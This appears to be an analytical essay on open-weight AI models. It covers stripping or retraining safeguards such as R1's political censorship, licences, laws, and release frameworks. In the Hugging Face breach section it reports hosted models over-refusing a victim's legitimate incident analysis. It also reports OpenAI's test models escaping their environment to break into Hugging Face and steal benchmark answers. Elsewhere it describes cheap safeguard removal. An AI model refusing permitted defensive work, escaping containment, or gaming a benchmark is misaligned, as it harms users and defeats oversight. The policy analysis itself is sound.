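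A hosting site's owner can delete modified models, but it can also delete legitimate forks or make a competitor's models harder to find. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia has released more than 500 of its own models on the site, so it would be hosting its rivals' models alongside them.

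## When removing a restriction is itself a check

Some restrictions in AI models mainly protect a government or a company, and removing them can help users without endangering many other people. The clearest case is political censorship in Chinese models, which two American companies largely trained out of DeepSeek-R1. Restrictions on hacking are harder to judge, because a model that can help investigate a break-in may also help someone commit one, and a model with no safeguards will help with both.

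### What DeepSeek-R1 censors

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1's censorship is in its downloadable weights as well as in DeepSeek's own chatbot. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three other models treated as harmless. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. An answer like this can mislead people more than a refusal, because they may not realise that it is censored.

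Not all Chinese models have this much censorship in their weights. When the researchers ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of the same questions. The model's official chatbot was much stricter, so users could avoid most of the censorship by downloading the model.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what triggers the refusals by giving ten models requests that differed only in their setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models refused far more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even if the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Preventing violence wouldn't require treating a rally in China differently from the same rally abroad. The pattern fits earlier research on Chinese internet censorship,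 which found that the authorities tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could lead people to gather. However, the experiment can't show whether regulation, training data or something else caused the refusals.

The censorship rarely affects ordinary business tasks. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that eight Chinese models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts to answer questions about companies' annual reports. Most of the refusals involved reports that mentioned Chinese political leaders.

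### R1 1776 and Microsoft's version

Soon after R1 came out in 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a derivative called R1 1776. Perplexity had trained R1 further on factual answers to about 40,000 questions covering some 300 censored topics. It tested both models on 1,000 questions, and human and AI judges rated about 85% of R1's answers as censored and none of R1 1776's.

Microsoft released its own derivative of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that it answered 99.3% of 3,300 test questions in 11 languages, while R1 1776 answered 99.1%. Microsoft had no reason to overstate a competitor's results, so this is better evidence for R1 1776 than Perplexity's own test. The original R1 answered about 45% of Microsoft's questions but only about 15% of Perplexity's without censorship, so the measured improvement depends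 heavily on the questions and the standard for judging answers.

An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their questions and compared R1 1776's answers with those they had got from the original R1. One AI judge rated R1's answer more accurate 62.5% of the time, and another did so 58% of the time. One of R1 1776's answers wrongly named the dissident Qin Yongmin as co-author of a manifesto that he had only signed. The result is a useful warning, although AI judges also make factual mistakes and the researchers were promoting their own approach over Perplexity's. Further training also seems to have had a side effect. Perplexity reported almost unchanged scores in maths and reasoning, but according to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card, R1 1776 did significantly worse on a maths test in Chinese.

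It is less clear what happened to R1's other safeguards. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports tests of censorship and reasoning but none of dangerous requests. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights and found that it still refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. But they tested a compressed copy, and compression had also brought back much of the political censorship. The copy refused ten groups of topics, mostly about Chinese politics, that the uncompressed version discussed freely. The uncompressed version might therefore have lost some safety refusals that the compressed one kept. Perplexity had not noticed that the censorship had returned and served the compressed copy to customers until it fixed the problem in April 2025.

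Microsoft took more care with the other safeguards. To remove restrictions that suited the Chinese government, it trained its model on about 350,000 examples on censored topics, but it also included 110,000 examples of when to refuse. In a test with 320 harmful requests, the model produced harmful material less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776. When asked how to steal three easily stolen cars, R1 and R1 1776 described what thieves do, while Microsoft's model declined to give instructions but mentioned some of the cars' weaknesses. Microsoft also added restrictions that suited its own interests. For example, its model refused on copyright grounds to reproduce the lyrics of "Piano Man", which the other two models attempted.

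A developer can remove one restriction and keep or even strengthen the others, but has to test each one separately to do so. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable component, not a mask that someone can simply take off.

The same freedom lets people add censorship. The 70-billion-weight version of R1 is derived from Meta's Llama, but it refused to answer questions about Chinese politics that Llama had answered. Perplexity removed restrictions that DeepSeek had added to an American model.

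R1 1776 limited what DeepSeek could impose on users by letting them run nearly the same model without the censorship. It doesn't seem to have changed how Chinese developers behave, since Liu and colleagues still found political restrictions in Chinese models more than a year later. Stability AI could loosen its image filter when users complained, but a Chinese company that gave in to foreign users on Tiananmen Square would be in trouble at home.

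### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face needed an AI model to investigate an attack on the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a break-in by autonomous AI agents that stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. To reconstruct the attack, the staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models.

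The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it looks harmful. Here the safeguards could detect attack code but could not detect that the sender was the victim. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already adjusting its rate of false alarms. It also reports one developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

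Hugging Face's staff switched to another developer's model, GLM-5.2, and used it as Z.ai had released it. They did not fork it or remove any safeguards. But GLM-5.2 was useful to them partly because, as SaferAI's tests had shown, it had so few built-in safeguards, and criminals could download the same file.

People drew much broader conclusions from the incident than Hugging Face did in its account. The company wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on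 tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway. Neither was neutral, since Delangue's company depends on open models and Sacks was arguing about competition with China. Hugging Face contained the attack and did not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers had been its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype on a hacking benchmark, with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses for the public. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers. This weakens the case for simply removing safeguards, since OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on the models that broke in. OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models.

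### Who decides what people may ask

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the free program that automatically removes safeguards, defends it on political grounds. Weidmann told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". These companies can also use their own models without the restrictions they place on everyone else. Weidmann argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

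OpenAI's test supports the factual part of this argument, because the company had versions with fewer restrictions than the public's. Programmes for approved users extend access to such versions to a few more organisations that the developer chooses. A journalist investigating an AI company, or a security researcher who wants to expose flaws in its products, might reasonably prefer not to ask that company for permission.

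The claim that modified models would close the gap in power is less convincing. OpenAI also has stronger models than anyone can download and far more computers to run them on. Someone running an unrestricted model on a laptop avoids refusals but is still at a disadvantage in everything else. That person may, however, gain a lot of power over someone weaker, such as an elderly target of a phishing email.

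Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at a university centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, watched a demonstration in which a modified model cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb. Hunter worries about the instructions such a model might give, and also about what its encouragement could do to someone with no other social contact. House members attended a similar demonstration in April 2026. Afterwards, one of them, Andy Ogles, warned that people could use these models to "build weapons of mass destruction". A demonstration doesn't show that the instructions would work, but Hunter's concern about encouragement applies even if they wouldn't.

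Other critics want to change who gets access. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that defenders are at a disadvantage if safeguards restrict them while attackers can get capable models elsewhere. In response to calls to remove safeguards, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, said companies should refine their access controls instead. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* included both remarks. The two views are compatible because better access controls could reduce the disadvantage Olejnik describes.

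Weidmann compares AI models to search engines, calling them tools that criminals will inevitably use along with everyone else. That is a good defence of a model that answers unpopular questions, but a weaker one of a model that will write a scam script and keep adapting it to the victim's replies for hours. People who dislike a software fork can ignore it, but scam victims can't opt out of a model that someone else chose to use on them.

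### Four tests for a contested restriction

Four questions help show whether removing a restriction works as a check, a leak or both. The table applies them to the three cases.

| | **Political censorship in R1** | **Limits on hacking help in hosted models** | **All safeguards in a general model** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does the restriction protect?** | Mainly the Chinese government, and developers who must obey it | Owners of computer systems, and the provider's reputation | Many people, including some users |
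| **Who bears the harm if it goes?** | Users, if the new answers are wrong | Victims of attacks | Victims of fraud and violence, and vulnerable users |
| **Can a developer remove it alone?** | Largely, with separate tests of the other safeguards | Partly | Not applicable, since all of them go |
| **Would vetted access meet the need?** | No | Often, if arranged beforehand | For some professional users |

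It can be hard to tell whom a restriction protects. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on topics sensitive in China. Many of these prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. Counting all the refusals as censorship would make a model with ordinary safeguards look like a propaganda tool. Censorship can also be mistaken for caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with campaigns to manipulate public opinion, used 50 true statements critical of China to check for censorship. It concluded that some of the apparent caution in models from two Chinese laboratories was censorship.

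Naseh and colleagues suggest comparing developers. They call a refusal global censorship if models from many companies refuse the request, and local censorship if only one developer's model does. This works well for Tiananmen Square, but it would also label a safeguard as local censorship if only one careful company had adopted it. Agreement among developers also doesn't prove that a restriction is about safety. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had researchers in Australia give ten commercial models identical political requests about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behaved as if authoritarian countries' speech laws applied to users elsewhere.

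In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) replace the harmful part of a request with a neutral question about whether the model can discuss the topic, and count a refusal as censorship. By this measure, most of the seven models they tested censored something. But a cautious model might also refuse a neutral question about, say, a terrorist campaign for non-political reasons.

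Asking who would be harmed avoids some of these problems and seems to be the most useful of the four questions. A wrong date from R1 1776 usually misleads the person who asked, while a modified model that helps a thief harms someone else. But a censor can always claim to be protecting third parties, for instance by saying that a protest would end in a riot, so the claim needs evidence. The question also works poorly for self-harm. A model that encourages a suicidal person harms mainly its own user, yet few people would consider removing the safeguard against this a check on corporate power.

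Users who want political answers shouldn't have to take a model that also helps with fraud, so it matters whether a developer can remove one restriction alone. Microsoft has tried this in cybersecurity. Its *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes a model trained to forget material on weapons, self-harm and other dangers unrelated to defending computers. Microsoft approves customers and monitors how they use the model. But removing a single restriction can still be dangerous, because someone could remove only the safeguard against helping with biological weapons.

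Vetted access would have suited Hugging Face better if the company had applied before the attack, because it had little time for an application while intruders were copying passwords. Even then, using a hosted model would have meant sending those passwords to another company. The vetting company may also have a conflict of interest. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI's programme that week, it would have needed OpenAI's approval to investigate what turned out to be OpenAI's own models. Vetting makes no sense for political censorship, because a reader who needs permission to ask about Tiananmen Square is still being censored.

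R1 1776 does well on all four questions, apart from the doubts about its other safeguards. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 was also justified, but that doesn't settle whether Z.ai should have released a model so willing to help with hacking. A general modified model does worst, even though many of its users have good reasons for wanting one. Vetting every novelist who asks about poisons would be absurd, but anyone who uploads a model for novelists also makes it available to people who want to poison someone.

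## What a developer can still promise after releasing weights

Neither the company that first released a model's weights nor someone who uploads a modified version can choose who uses that version. The company can still promise to test models thoroughly and withhold any that are too dangerous, and it can describe how its published files behave. But it can't promise to monitor, repair or withdraw copies that other people hold, and neither licences nor current laws give it that power.

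### Before, at and after release

A developer's safety commitments can concern its conduct before release, the state of the model at release, or its control over the model afterwards.

Forks can't break a developer's promises about what it does before release. If it promised to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and did so, it has kept that promise. But the results may become less informative, because a test of the original is little evidence of how a retrained copy will behave. The developer therefore has to test retrained versions too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer can keep a promise to withhold a model only if it keeps the weights secure. In February 2023 Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights.

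A promise about the model's state at release applies only to the published files. Users can check that they have those files by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. A developer can truthfully say that its files refused 95% of the requests in a particular test, but not that every copy will keep refusing them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes this kind of promise last longer, but not forever.

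After releasing weights, a developer can no longer promise most forms of continuing control. Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai helped to write, is adapted from an earlier one for AI models in general. Under the earlier framework, developers could manage a medium level of risk by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people used the model. All these measures require the developer to control access to the model.

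As partial substitutes, a developer can publish a repaired version, look for modified copies on public sites, and study misuse of its own hosted service for clues to possible misuse elsewhere. It can also hide an identifying signal in the weights to help investigators trace a derivative to its source. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove such signals with some effort and that monitoring of released models remains underdeveloped.

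| Promise | After release | In someone else's fork |
|---|---|---|
| **To test for dangerous abilities** | Already kept | Informative only if the tests included retraining |
| **To withhold a model above a set limit** | Holds unless the weights leak | No fork can exist without the weights |
| **That the model refuses harmful requests** | True of the published files | True until someone trains the refusals away |
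| **That the model lacks certain knowledge** | True of the published files | True until someone restores or supplies it |
| **To filter and monitor use** | Possible on the developer's own service | Not possible |
| **To repair flaws** | Possible in a new version | Only if the fork's maintainers adopt the repair |
| **To withdraw the model** | The developer can stop distributing it | Existing copies still work |

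### Meta's framework

Most of the promises in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concern conduct before release. The second version, dated April 7, 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and assigns it one of three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the disaster scenarios that Meta has defined, so Meta can deploy it.
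- **High:** deploying the model could contribute to one of them, so Meta must first add safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could contribute, or deploying it could make a scenario possible in a way that Meta can't prevent. Meta then restricts development as well.

Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple challenges, giving it ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta gives it harder tests. The model then counts as high-risk if, for instance, it can break into a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

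When Meta plans to release a model's weights, it promises to assume that an attacker can train the model further. It also promises to train the model for dangerous tasks itself, to estimate the most the model could do. Meta can keep both promises whatever happens to the weights later.

One of the refusal standards in Meta's framework requires a model above the moderate risk level to respond safely in at least 80% of cases on a biological weapons test, and in at least 40% when testers use common tricks to get around its safeguards. A hosted model can keep meeting that standard, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Read strictly, the framework would rule out the open release of almost any high-risk model, since no developer has shown safeguards that reliably withstand retraining.

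Meta's plans may test what a developer can promise after releasing weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced the risks of its Muse Spark model enough for release in Meta AI, a product that Meta hosts. Meta's report on a related model, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, says that tests of both models without safeguards could not rule out a high risk from chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, Meta said it planned to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Safeguards on a hosted product can't justify releasing the weights, so Meta would need evidence that the new version is less dangerous without safeguards or that its built-in safeguards withstand retraining.

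Meta can also change its promises. In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, the rule was "Do not release" for high-risk models and "Stop" for critical ones. These are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". At the same time, Meta made it easier for a model to count as high-risk, since it now only has to contribute substantially to a disaster rather than be essential to one. More models will therefore need safeguards, but Meta can release any model if it considers the safeguards good enough. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, make that decision.

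Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can follow a careful procedure and still publish a model with weak safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe the release as an example of good practice. Selected security partners tested the model first, then customers could use it through an API, and Z.ai published the weights last. But Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards.

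### Whom licences bind

Developers also try to keep some control by legal means. A licence lets people use, copy and change a model under certain conditions. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, such as fraud or weapons development, and may be part of the licence or a separate document.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found a licence for 425 models but an acceptable-use policy for only 106. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use, covered 307. The model cards, the descriptions that accompany the files, mentioned safety for 376 models, but often only in a general warning that the model might produce harmful content.

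A developer could enforce its terms through copyright or contract, but both are uncertain. Copyright lets developers enforce software licences because copying a program without permission is illegal. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright. However, copyright requires a human author, and a computer sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues say there is no settled precedent, but they think weights are less likely than code to qualify for copyright.

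A contract requires agreement, and people who must click to accept terms before downloading a model have probably given it. US courts are more sceptical of terms that users can only read by following a link, especially if users had no reason to notice the link. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it. Most Qwen models also come under Apache 2.0, so a user could argue that the licence already permits what the policy forbids.

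Some licences require people to pass on the original terms with any derivative. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) lists Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's models as examples. In practice, derivatives often carry more permissive licences than their parents, as the family trees on Hugging Face showed. Someone who downloads such a derivative may never have seen or agreed to the original terms.

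There seems to be no public case of a developer suing to enforce a use policy against someone running downloaded weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. To sue, a developer would first have to learn of the misuse, identify the user, and find a court with authority over them.

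Licences restrict honest companies more than criminals. Airbnb's lawyers will read a clause about large commercial users, while a scammer will ignore the clause about fraud. A restrictive licence can therefore make it harder for companies to leave a developer without preventing much misuse. Meta recently loosened its licence terms. On August 10, 2026, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta chose Apache 2.0 and dropped Llama's use policy, its limit on companies with many users and its conditions on redistribution. The change gave users a lot more freedom and probably did little harm to safety.

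Chae and colleagues would rather strengthen the terms. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 written for models, with a use policy attached. They also want each model to have a standard safety card that lists the models it descends from, what influenced its safety training, and how it behaved in realistic tests of misuse. They accept that lawsuits will rarely work, but argue that clear rules shape what the community considers acceptable and give hosting sites a basis for removing models.

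The safety card would help people who fork a model in good faith, without burdening users. A company that fine-tunes Qwen needs to know which safeguards to test again. The attached policy is riskier for users, since a developer could include terms that protect its business. Meta did this when it forbade people to use Llama's output to improve competing models.

### What the law asks of developers and modifiers

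The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires a model's provider to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

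Most of these duties concern what a developer does up to release. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would only end official distribution. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model after release and therefore encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards and clear documentation.

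Someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a change as significant if it used more than a third as much computation as the original training. Composer 2, Cursor's fork of Kimi K2.5, would easily exceed that threshold.

Removing safeguards takes far less. If a model cost $100 million to train, a third of that would be about $33 million, or nearly 28,000 times Vonk's estimate of $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications fall far below the line. The line measures how much work went into a modification, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the result is, though it does spare a clinic that fine-tunes a model on medical notes a great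 deal of paperwork. Other laws still apply, and someone who commits fraud with a modified model can go to prison.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish basic information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false statements about their compliance.

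Under SB 53, the state can enforce promises that a company the size of Meta makes about what it will do before releasing a model. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Someone who modifies a model counts as a frontier developer only if the computation they used themselves meets the law's very high computing threshold, so the law imposes no requirements on people who strip safeguards at home.

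New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027, and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. None of the three laws forbids releasing weights as such.

### Marginal risk and safety margins

A model's marginal risk is the harm its release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Tse and colleagues propose keeping testing in proportion to this risk by comparing each model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at the same level would need standard tests, and one far below them would need only simpler checks.

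Comparing a model with other open-weight models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, lets small increases in danger add up. Meta's disaster scenarios avoid this problem because their baseline is what people could do without frontier AI. A rival's dangerous release therefore doesn't justify one by Meta. But Meta might also withhold a model that would have added no danger, and users would lose an alternative.

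Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 people a year try to get help with an attack from a hosted model, and its safeguards stop all but 50 of them, or 95%. If the developer releases the weights, all 1,000 might get help. For the total danger to stay the same, the model would have to be 20 times less useful to each of them. The true ratio is unknown, and it would be smaller for a model that few people have the hardware to run.

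One framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can fully release a green-zone model because even modified copies pose an acceptable risk. A yellow-zone model should have a staged or restricted release, and a red-zone model should not be released. If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, others will have to deal with the consequences, for example by strengthening their defences. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the limits for open weights should be, so two developers could apply it in good faith to the same model and reach opposite decisions, particularly if one needs the publicity of a release.

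### What the proposals cost users

Several proposals aim to limit leaks while leaving users some freedom to fork or switch. Each makes it harder for users to leave, though to very different degrees.

| Proposal | How it limits leaks | Cost to users' ability to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged or delayed release** | Gives testers and defenders time to prepare | The alternatives they can download are older |
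| **Wider safety margins** | Keeps the most dangerous weights private | No downloadable alternative to the most capable models |
| **Vetted access to a hosted model** | The provider can monitor users and cut them off | Users never get a copy |
| **Vetted downloads** | Fewer people receive the weights | Only approved users can leave with a copy |
| **Duties on registries** | Makes modified models harder to find | Registries may remove or reject legitimate forks |

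The earlier switching example gives a rough estimate of what delay costs users. The firm there could move to a rival's open-weight model for $25,000 a year, and each extra year of lag would add $40,000. If the rival held back its weights for two more weeks, the cost would rise by about $1,500. Six more months would add $20,000, so the firm's current supplier could impose a burden of up to $45,000 a year before the firm had reason to leave. Short delays therefore cost users little, but long ones seriously weaken the check on developers' power. Short delays also help defenders, though less than long ones would, because many companies take months to repair known flaws.

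Wider margins have no downside for most users while open-weight models are well below the limit. Users start to lose out once the leading open models cross it, because closed models could then keep improving while open ones stood still. The gap between them would grow every year, and open models would do less to limit closed developers' prices.

Vetted access to a hosted model helps safety because the provider keeps control, but that control also makes it harder for users to leave. Anthropic's customers had access to Fable 5 until a government order ended it. Vetted downloads are better for those who qualify because they can keep their copies, but one dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights public, as the Llama leak showed. The developer also chooses who qualifies and may be slow to approve a competitor.

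Tse and colleagues think that registries and hosting services are the natural place for identity checks and monitoring, since people can now use the model without going through its developer. Requiring these services to check uploads could also block models that advertise their lack of safeguards. But strict rules encourage registries to remove anything doubtful, and a small group that maintains a fork has less time to contest removals than a large company. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, such a law would also give Nvidia, which develops its own models, more reasons to inspect and reject its rivals' work.

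Staged release with a short delay seems the best of these for moderately dangerous models, provided the developer uses the delay to test retrained versions and is willing to cancel the release. For a model that could substantially help with biological weapons, a few weeks' delay would achieve little. A promise to withhold the weights is then the only one the developer can be reasonably sure of keeping, and the loss to users is worth accepting.

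### Where to place responsibility

Some critics want governments to enforce such a limit. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews mean little unless the government can ban dangerous models that fail them. Özcan and colleagues would let developers open a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. They point out that one company may refuse to release a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after little testing. Voluntary frameworks can't prevent this, which is a strong reason for a common rule.

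The main objection to a ban is that it wouldn't apply abroad. The Tech Policy Press article quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says that people share weights around the world within minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. This is true of weights that are already public. The objection is weaker against reviewing models before release, when only one company has the files and a government can still affect its decision. Even then, a foreign developer may release a similar model a few months later.

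Gomes thinks restrictions could make matters worse. By the counts he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these offer the chips that AI models need. Governments and companies elsewhere often can't train a leading model, so downloading one may be their best chance of controlling their own AI. If restrictions block those downloads, Gomes expects these governments and companies to depend more on foreign cloud services or to get models through unsupervised channels.

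The evidence for this displacement is suggestive at best. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased the total danger. The survey also covered public AI services, not open weights.

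He also argues that restriction doesn't address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But OpenAI still controlled the altered version.

Gomes would instead build controls into hardware. Chips could confirm which program they are running, and rules could limit large computations that lack such confirmation. An international body, somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. This might let people download weights freely while making large-scale misuse harder. It would do little to prevent misuse of small models on existing laptops. It could also restrict users' freedom more than any of the other proposals, because whoever controlled the confirmation system could decide which forks run.

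Others would place responsibility on whoever deploys a model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and recommends that policymakers focus on the companies that provide access to models. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised product liability rules, companies that deploy a modified model can be liable for defects. Holding deployers responsible preserves almost all of the freedom to fork. It works for a company that adapts Qwen for customer service, since that company controls the final product and can pay damages, but not for an anonymous uploader or a criminal running a model on a laptop. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who should be responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

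### The American debate in 2026

The US government first used export controls on an AI model on June 12, when it restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run anywhere. The order worked because Anthropic hosted its models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right points.

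In July the US and Chinese governments both seemed to be turning against open weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Trump administration looked certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, while Beijing was considering export limits on its own models. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions", warning that these would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). In August, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. The signatories have commercial reasons to favour open models, just as closed developers have reasons to fear them.

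The administration then presented the voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release that the president had ordered in June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the system covers only closed models, sets a 30-day review period, and includes text that prevents it from being read as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models.

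The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because open-weight models are the ones that most need a review before release. It also gives developers a small reason to publish the weights of a model they would otherwise have submitted for review. One argument for it is that American open-weight models were well behind closed ones, so reviewers had less to find.

Constitutional law may limit how far Congress can regulate model weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should protect free speech anyway. No federal law seems to stop an American company from releasing weights. Even the limits on Chinese models that the House report proposed in November would apply only to certain uses, and everyone else could still download the models.
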